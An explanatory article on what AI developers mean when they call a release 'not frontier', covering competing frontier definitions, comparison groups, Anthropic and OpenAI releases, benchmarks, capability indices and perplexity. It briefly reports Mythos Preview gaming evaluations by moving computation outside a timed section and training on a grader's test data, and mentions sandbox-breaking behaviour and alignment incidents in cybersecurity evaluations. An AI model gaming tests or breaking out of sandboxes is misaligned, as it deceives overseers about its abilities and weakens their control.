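# AI releases described as not advancing the capability frontier

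## What is being claimed when a release is called "not frontier"

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models several times a year. They sometimes say that a new model is not a frontier model, or that it is no more capable than the best earlier models. This description matters because companies and legislators tie safety tests, published reports and legal duties to frontier models.

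In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model.

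OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model. To check that claim, a reader needs a definition of "frontier model." Anthropic said that its new model does not exceed an earlier one, Mythos Preview, which a reader can check by ranking the two on some measure of capability. In Anthropic's sentence, the capability frontier is the highest level of capability that any of the company's own models has reached on a stated measure.

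Either claim can be true while the other is false. A new model that exactly equals the best existing one does not advance the capability frontier, yet it is among the most capable models of its time. Meta described roughly this situation in October 2026, when it said that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If Meta is right, Muse Wonder is a frontier model that does not advance the frontier. Opus 4.8 may be another such case, since a model can be second to one other and still be among the best of its time. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic called it the company's most capable general-access model, meaning the most capable one open to any customer.

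A release can outperform the earlier model it is compared with and still fall short of the frontier. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 series, scored 50.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. GPT-4o mini, an earlier small model, scored 40.2%. But OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 77.2%, so GPT-4.1 nano would not have been called a frontier model.

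The full-size GPT-4.1 is a harder case. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, it scored 54.6%, ahead of every other OpenAI model in the company's launch table (49.3% for o3-mini, 41.0% for o1, 38.0% for GPT-4.5). OpenAI also claimed a state-of-the-art result of 72.0% on the long-video part of Video-MME, a test of questions about videos. But GPT-4.1 scored only 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where o3-mini scored 87.3%. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, a commentary from launch week, shows that it also trailed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro badly, 38.3% to 51.9%, on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model is sound if "frontier" refers to overall ability, but not if a record on one test is enough.

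OpenAI later supported the membership claim with a comparison claim. McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* reports that when the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote that the model "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". OpenAI released o3, a stronger model, in the same week as GPT-4.1 but after it, so customers could not have checked this comparison on the day GPT-4.1 appeared.

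### How developers make, group and review models

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the model shifts towards those that score well. OpenAI describes its o-series, which includes o3, as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning on "chains of thought", the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A developer can repeat post-training on the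 same base model, so several releases can share one base.

Most developers sell models in families, with tiers that trade capability against speed and price. The GPT-4.1 family had three tiers, and OpenAI charged $2.00 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for the full model, $0.40 for mini and $0.10 for nano. Google's Gemini 4 family of late 2026 has four. A roundup of that November's releases on the technology site TecAdmin (2026) describes Carbon as the most capable at reasoning and Hydrogen as the fast everyday model, with Neon and Argon priced between or alongside them. A family name therefore covers several levels of capability, and a statement about "GPT-4.1" may be true of nano but disputable for the full model.

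A developer uses a system card to report a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the reasoning behind its release. The developer's safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities require which tests and protections. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

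A capability threshold stays fixed unless the developer changes it, whereas the frontier moves with every stronger model. A release can therefore meet one standard without meeting the other. In *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI said that o3 "pushes the frontier", yet the company's Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Seven months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 as the "next iteration" of GPT-5. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5. A modest update can thus require stronger protections than a model that advanced the frontier earlier in the same year.

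### Exceeding the best models, or matching them

Whether a release counts as "frontier" depends on the definition, and definitions already disagreed in 2023. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out the explicit focus on frontier models as the announcement's notable feature. Where the commitments mention particular models, the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* limits them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful overall than any yet released.

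Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its founding announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The British government used a looser definition for the AI Safety Summit it hosted that autumn at Bletchley Park. Its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models".

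The two definitions differ on a new model that only matches the best existing one. In a note published within days of the White House commitments, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments would not cover a new model only as capable as GPT-4, the best general-purpose system at the time. Another company could build such a model, with whatever dangers GPT-4 carried, and only the British definition would count it as frontier AI.

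Taken literally, "exceed" also means that a model loses frontier status on release, because it becomes one of the most advanced existing models and cannot exceed itself. The Forum presumably meant models that exceeded the rest when they appeared, since it asked its members to "develop and deploy" frontier models. The British wording allows several models to be frontier at once, and the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples.

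The Forum has since widened its definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", on ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it wanted to admit more organisations than those with the current best model. The table applies the four wordings to three imaginary general-purpose models.

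| Definition | Beats every existing model | Ties with the best | Trails the best, but beats every model in wide use for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Frontier | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Frontier | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| UK AI Safety Summit, 2023 | Frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Frontier Model Forum, later wording | Frontier | Frontier, unless the best model is itself a year old | Frontier |

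If a model must exceed the best existing models to count as frontier, then calling a release "not frontier" means it does not beat the best in the industry. The membership claim becomes a comparison claim against the whole industry. The two claims differ only if a model can also count as frontier by matching the best or trailing it slightly.

According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, when reporters asked about GPT-4.1, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's revised Preparedness Framework and the strict 2023 wording about models more powerful than the current industry frontier. GPT-4.1 did not meet that standard, given its results in mathematics and science, but it probably met the Forum's later one. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o across the board, and GPT-4o was only eleven months old at the time. The models that had been in wide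 use for a year were all older than GPT-4o and mostly weaker.

Ties at the top are common enough that the choice of wording matters. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published by thezvi in November 2026, discusses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum effort setting, but at a more moderate setting it tied with its rivals at 62. A strict "exceed" test would therefore make frontier status depend on how much computing effort the tester allowed.

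Neither the Forum's 2023 wording nor the British wording makes clear whether "existing" models include those a company has built but not released. The White House text refers to released models. In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If unreleased models count as existing, a company could release the strongest system the public has ever used and still truthfully state that it does not advance the frontier.

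### Kinds of release

Developers use the word "release" for very different changes to a product. The largest change is a new base model, which the developer pretrains from scratch. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a likely example. OpenAI presented it as a research preview in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* and later described the aim as experimenting with "a large, compute-intensive model". Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, is probably another. TecAdmin gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

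More often, a developer trains an existing base further. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, fits this description, although Anthropic did not explain the method in detail. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes it as an updated version of Opus 4 with "incremental improvements", designed to behave much like its predecessor. Opus 4.8, an upgrade of Opus 4.7, looks like a similar case from 2026.

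However, further post-training can produce a large gain. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o, and a remark quoted in the discussion of *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* describes o1 as GPT-4o "with reasoning". If that is right, one of the steepest improvements of the period came from further post-training of an old base model.

Smaller models form another group. Some are made by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". GPT-4.1 mini (2025) matched or beat GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost, and OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini in 2026. These releases rarely raise the best score on any test, but they give many more users capabilities that were recently expensive.

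A developer can also change a deployed model and keep its name. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new model beat the August version on every listed safety test but did slightly worse than the October version on four of them, so the two GPT-5 Instant versions differed measurably. Sometimes the developer announces the change, as when OpenAI adjusted the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 and recorded it in its *Model Release Notes*. Sometimes users get little notice. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 for software developers, it mentioned that it had already "gradually incorporated" many of the same improvements into ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, which kept the same name.

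Other releases keep the same underlying model but change the product built around it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026, are one model with different safeguards (the classifiers, access limits and monitoring that restrict harmful use). TecAdmin reports that Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and that only organisations verified by Anthropic can use it. A claim comparing the model's abilities with those of other models would apply equally to both products, even though they offer users quite different things.

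A price change alters even less. Google set the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on 1 December 2026 without changing the models. Price cuts more often come with a new model, as with Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1.

A "mid-cycle release" is a model or update that appears between a developer's major generations. It is usually an existing base model with further post-training, a smaller member of a current family, or an update to a deployed model. Opus 4.1 in 2025 and Opus 4.8 in 2026 are typical examples. A new base model more often starts a new generation, and few people would call a price change or new safeguards a new model.

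Version numbers are a poor guide to whether a release advances the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, then replaced GPT-4.5 with it for software developers. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* complains that the whole point of version numbers is to go in order. A small step in the number can also accompany a large step in capability. Fable 5.2 is numbered just one step above Fable 5.1, but TecAdmin describes it as Anthropic's new top model, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on almost every capability the company tested.

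Outsiders can rarely tell how a model was built. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, a report on the new line-up, pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini. Readers of the launch-week commentary tried to work out which models shared a base from their prices and training data cutoff dates. One reader concluded that o3 was GPT-4.1 with reasoning added. If that guess is right, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI called "not frontier", has the same base as o3, which came out the same week and which OpenAI said "pushes the frontier".

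## Which models the release is compared with

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier and named Mythos Preview at the end of the sentence. Without a comparison like this, the claim would be neither true nor false, because Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview but more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It advances the frontier only if Mythos Preview is left out of the comparison.

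A comparison claim therefore depends on a comparison group, which is the set of earlier models that count. The comparison model is the strongest member of the group. There are four main candidates for the group:

- all of the developer's own models, including internal ones that only its staff can use;
- the developer's restricted-access models, which only selected organisations can use;
- the developer's general-access models, which any customer can use;
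- every model available from anyone, including rivals' products but not the models that companies keep to themselves.

The developer's full set of models includes both its restricted-access and its general-access models, so a model that beats everything in the full set also beats everything in either group. A model that beats everything the company has sold may still trail one that it keeps in-house. Counting internal models therefore makes "advances our frontier" a stronger claim and "does not advance our frontier" a weaker one.

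### How Anthropic's wording changed during 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview and called the model "our most capable frontier model to date". It compared the model with Opus 4.6, which it called its previous frontier model. Anthropic also wrote that in many areas Mythos Preview went substantially beyond any model it had trained before, a comparison that includes internal models. Only partner organisations that maintain important software could use Mythos Preview, and only for cybersecurity.

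Nine days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to all customers. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of the model's safety report, calls it Anthropic's "newest frontier model". Opus 4.7 may well have been among the best models of its time, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced the week before. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic places the capabilities of Opus 4.8 between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

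Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Besides the sentence about Mythos Preview, the card says more briefly that Opus 4.8 "does not advance our capability frontier". The word "our" limits the comparison to Anthropic's own models. Quoting the claim without that word makes it sound as if it covers the whole industry.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Fable 5 for general access, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "advances our capability frontier" and is the most capable model the company has ever trained. In the launch announcement, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with a narrower group, saying that it exceeded any model the company had "ever made generally available". The same announcement calls Opus 4.8 "our next-most-capable model", though Anthropic had ranked it below Mythos Preview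 twelve days earlier. The new description is correct only if restricted-access models are excluded, which the announcement does not say explicitly.

Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June. Anthropic called it the company's most capable Sonnet-class model, but said that it does not advance the frontier "compared to more capable Opus- or Mythos-class models". Anthropic was comparing the release with whole classes of model rather than one particular model. It also implicitly compared Sonnet 5 with earlier Sonnet models, which is the relevant comparison for a Sonnet customer deciding whether to upgrade.

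On 24 July the comparison model changed from a restricted-access model to a general-access one. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the company's strongest general-access model. The change is smaller than it looks because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards block many requests in biology and cybersecurity, so comparing Opus 5 with it in those fields would reveal little about underlying ability. Anthropic instead used Mythos 5 for comparisons in those fields and in AI research and development (R&D).

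Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5 in cybersecurity and was comparable in AI R&D. It matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on automated tests in biology and chemistry, but Anthropic cited additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger. Anthropic's claim included the word "overall", which allows for such exceptions.

On 1 September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". It is unclear whose frontier Anthropic meant. It reported record results on several outside benchmarks, which suggests the whole industry's, but it also called Mythos 5 "our previous frontier model", which suggests that of its own models. The claim covers only the fields it names. On the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found only modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

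Opus 5.5 came out later that month. According to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on price and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on coding. Engadget itself said Opus 5.5 performs similarly to Fable 5.1 at a lower cost. It did not report Anthropic saying whether Opus 5.5 advanced the frontier.

The release of 9 November attracted claims about several different groups:

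- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, describes Fable 5.2 as the company's "most capable model for technical work", which limits the claim to one company and one kind of work.
- Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that it performs much better than any Anthropic model released before it, which leaves out internal models.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, called Mythos 5.2 "the world's most powerful model", which brings in every rival.

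Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions improvements "in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision" over the earlier Fable and Mythos models.

### Opus 4.8 under each comparison group

The verdict on Opus 4.8 depends on which of the four groups a reader has in mind.

| Comparison group | Comparison model on 28 May 2026 | Does Opus 4.8 advance the frontier? |
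|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including internal ones | Mythos Preview, or a stronger unreleased model | No |
| Anthropic's restricted-access models | Mythos Preview | No |
| Anthropic's general-access models | Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Models available from anyone | Mythos Preview, or a stronger rival | No if restricted-access models count; otherwise it depends on rivals' models |

Anthropic named Mythos Preview as its most capable model. But it released Mythos 5 only twelve days after Opus 4.8, so it had presumably trained most or all of Mythos 5 by the time it released Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier when compared with either Mythos model.

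The "yes" comes from Anthropic's own finding that Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all evaluations.

The last row is the least certain. Some organisations outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, so it counts as an available model, and Opus 4.8 does not beat it. If only general-access models count, the answer depends on what OpenAI, Google and others were selling in May. Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 only against other Claude models, so its statement cannot settle that.

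### What the public can use

From 7 April to 9 June, Mythos Preview was the strongest model Anthropic had announced. In that time, customers without access to it received two upgrades, neither of which advanced Anthropic's frontier. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, vision and following instructions, according to All Things How, though worse at finding several pieces of information in a long text. Opus 4.8 then improved on Opus 4.7 in almost every area.

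The comparison also depends on safeguards, which change what customers get. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with safeguards off, but the two performed about equally with safeguards on. Ordinary customers, who use the models with safeguards on, therefore gained little in cybersecurity from the release.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. So Fable 5 raised the general-access frontier much less in the fields its safeguards cover than in software engineering.

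Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. This gives customers more access to the newest model, in addition to any gain in capability.

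The best general-access model can also change without a new release. According to Gangwar, government directives led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models earlier in the year. Anthropic later announced that it had restored access to Fable 5. Until then, Opus 4.8 was presumably again the strongest Claude model open to the public.

### Release order and unreleased models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview before the weaker Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so it could announce only one advance. If it had released Opus 4.7 first, then Opus 4.8, then Mythos Preview, each would have been the most capable Claude model the public knew of on the day it appeared, and Anthropic could have announced three advances with the same models.

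The order in which Anthropic announced its models does not affect the comparison if internal models are counted. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card, so both Opus models trailed its best internal model.

Outsiders cannot fully check a comparison that includes internal models, because they cannot see which ones exist. If Anthropic had released an improved Opus model in March and said that it did not advance the company's frontier, the public would not have known which model it was being compared with. Leaving internal models out makes the claim easier to check, but the developer can then influence the result by choosing the order in which it releases its models.

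METR, an independent research organisation that studies AI risks, spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November covers three unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had estimated a few months earlier when they were using Mythos 5. These are informal self-reports, but they suggest that the internal model was well ahead of Mythos 5.

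These dates make some earlier statements hard to interpret. On 1 September, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 versions of its "latest and most capable" model, although it had finished training Model 2 in July. The statement is true if Model 2 was weaker, if it was an early version of the same model, or if Anthropic meant only released models, but the wording does not show which.

Outside investigators can help, but they can publish only what the developer allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and it would apply equally to a detailed comparison between a new release and an unreleased model.

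Estimates of progress also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. Adding the internal models raises the estimated rate of improvement from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

### OpenAI's Astra and Sol

OpenAI also released its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, before launching two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in September. Engadget reports that OpenAI trained both cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's.

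Within OpenAI, the obvious model to compare GPT-6 Sol with is Astra. Engadget describes the new models as offering similar performance at lower cost and reports no claim that Sol is better. On that evidence, Sol does not advance OpenAI's frontier. It is a clear improvement on its predecessor in the GPT-5.6 series, however, making about half as many factual mistakes according to OpenAI. OpenAI also says that Sol matches a rival's product, Fable 5.1, in coding for less money.

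Version numbers alone do not show which models to compare either. GPT-6.1 Sol has a higher number than GPT-6 Astra, but its name marks it as a successor to GPT-6 Sol, which is in a different tier from Astra. A developer could accurately describe such an update as its best Sol model and also say that it does not advance the company's frontier.

Comparing a release only with its own company's models can also hide a lead over another company. Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode. If Opus 5.5 was no better than Fable 5.1, it did not advance Anthropic's frontier, but it may still have been better at coding than the strongest model OpenAI was selling.

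### Whether developers should use their own best model

The main argument for comparing a release with the developer's own best model is that the developer has already assessed that model under the same safety framework. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. If that is right, a weaker model of the same kind should not raise that risk.

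A developer can also compare its own models under better conditions. Help Net Security reports that in a cybersecurity test using 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with a version of Opus 5.5 whose safeguards it had disabled. A company normally cannot disable the safeguards on a competitor's model. For competitors' models, Anthropic relies mostly on the results those companies publish or on public leaderboards, although it sometimes runs the tests itself.

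This argument supports comparing the release with the best model the developer has assessed for danger, which may not be its best model. If nobody has examined a stronger internal model for danger, its existence is no evidence that a weaker one is safe. Publishing the assessment also helps, because outsiders can then judge the baseline for themselves.

One objection is that any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. In July Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, meaning the risk that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "very low", partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and Opus 5 showed no new alignment problems. By 1 September Anthropic was rating alignment risk one step higher, as "low", saying that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. This weakened one of the premises behind Opus 5's rating, although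 the model itself had not changed.

METR raised a related doubt about automated AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said that Opus 5, released nine days later, was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI R&D. If the earlier models had crossed the threshold, this comparison is less reassuring than it seemed. But Anthropic also judged directly that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers.

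Ranking models by capability also misses risks that come from wider access. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview under restrictive terms, whereas any customer could use Opus 4.8. Anthropic recognised this difference and considered additional ways a widely available model could cause harm, including by undermining decisions within major governments.

The company's own best model is also a poor guide to the state of the industry. A developer far behind its rivals can release its best model yet and give the public no new capabilities, while a leading developer can release a model that is weaker than its own best but still better than anything its rivals sell.

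A safety review can reasonably compare a release with the best model already assessed, as long as the developer also checks what has changed, including who will have access. Customers and journalists also need a comparison with generally available models. Anthropic gave both comparisons for Opus 4.8, but in different parts of a system card of more than 200 pages, so a short quotation is likely to include only one.

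## How capability is measured and how large a difference counts

A developer that has named a comparison model still has to choose how to measure the two models, and which one looks more capable can depend on the measure. The Mythos Preview card lists earlier models' results on Anthropic's tests of AI research skill. In a task about training a language model faster, Opus 4.6 achieved an average speedup of 34 times, about double the 16.5 times of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In a task about writing a compiler, however, Opus 4.6 passed 65.8% of the complex tests, while Opus 4.5 passed 69.4%.

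### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard design, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Developers can calculate training compute before testing the model, which makes it convenient for legislators, and several laws set thresholds based on it.

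Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute from hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days.

But compute measures what a developer put into a model, which can differ a lot from what the model can do. According to Transformer, OpenAI would have needed about 10^27 operations to pretrain GPT-5 if the model had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which would make GPT-5 a step backwards if pretraining compute were the only measure.

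Training compute does not account for better training methods, post-training that uses little compute, distillation from a larger model, or the time a finished model spends reasoning about each question. These can matter more than the amount of training compute. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute.

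### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so it comes closer to measuring ability. But it covers a narrow range of skills, strong models eventually solve nearly all of it, and a model can sometimes raise its score without doing the intended work.

Anthropic ran into the last two problems when testing Mythos Preview. It stopped reporting research tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer separated recent generations of models. The model also found new ways to cheat. In the training-speed task, it moved the real computation outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic removed the trials its checks flagged and had people validate the top scores, but a reader who sees only a final percentage cannot tell whether a developer did this.

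Whether a model advances the frontier can depend on the success rate required, even on a single benchmark. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Opus 4.5 was therefore an advance for users who can tolerate failure half the time, but little improvement for those who need reliability.

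### Combined indices

An index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all known results. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. Suppose a is 0.1. A model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, one 20 points above should score 88%, and one 40 points above should score 98%. No model needs to have taken every test, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if few benchmarks suit both.

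The same formula explains why indices become less precise at the top. A model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 98% and one 50 points above it would score 99%, a gap that noise can easily hide. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built its own version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide margin of error. To estimate the error, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight. AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's public scores because the two datasets overlap only slightly.

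Anthropic uses the index to measure the speed of progress, drawing the trend only through models that advance its frontier. Opus 4.7 had no direct effect on the calculation because Mythos Preview already scored higher. The earlier trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above that trend and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it, the latter equal to roughly five months of progress at the old rate. But the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend in the trend line.

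METR's later estimate, that Anthropic had improved at 1.9 times its earlier pace since October 2025, was similarly sensitive. Its 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If tuning is the reason, the index partly reflects how much a developer has tuned its models to the benchmarks.

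### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure of capability that needs no benchmark tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, including agreed limits on development. bdnews24 (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

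Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, calculates −ln p, and averages the result over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to this average, so a lower value of either means the model predicted the text better.

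Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.77, which gives a perplexity of about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Pachocki gave these log-perplexities and described the abilities that came with them. The third column converts his figures into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming he used natural logarithms.

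| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" on those problems |
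| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

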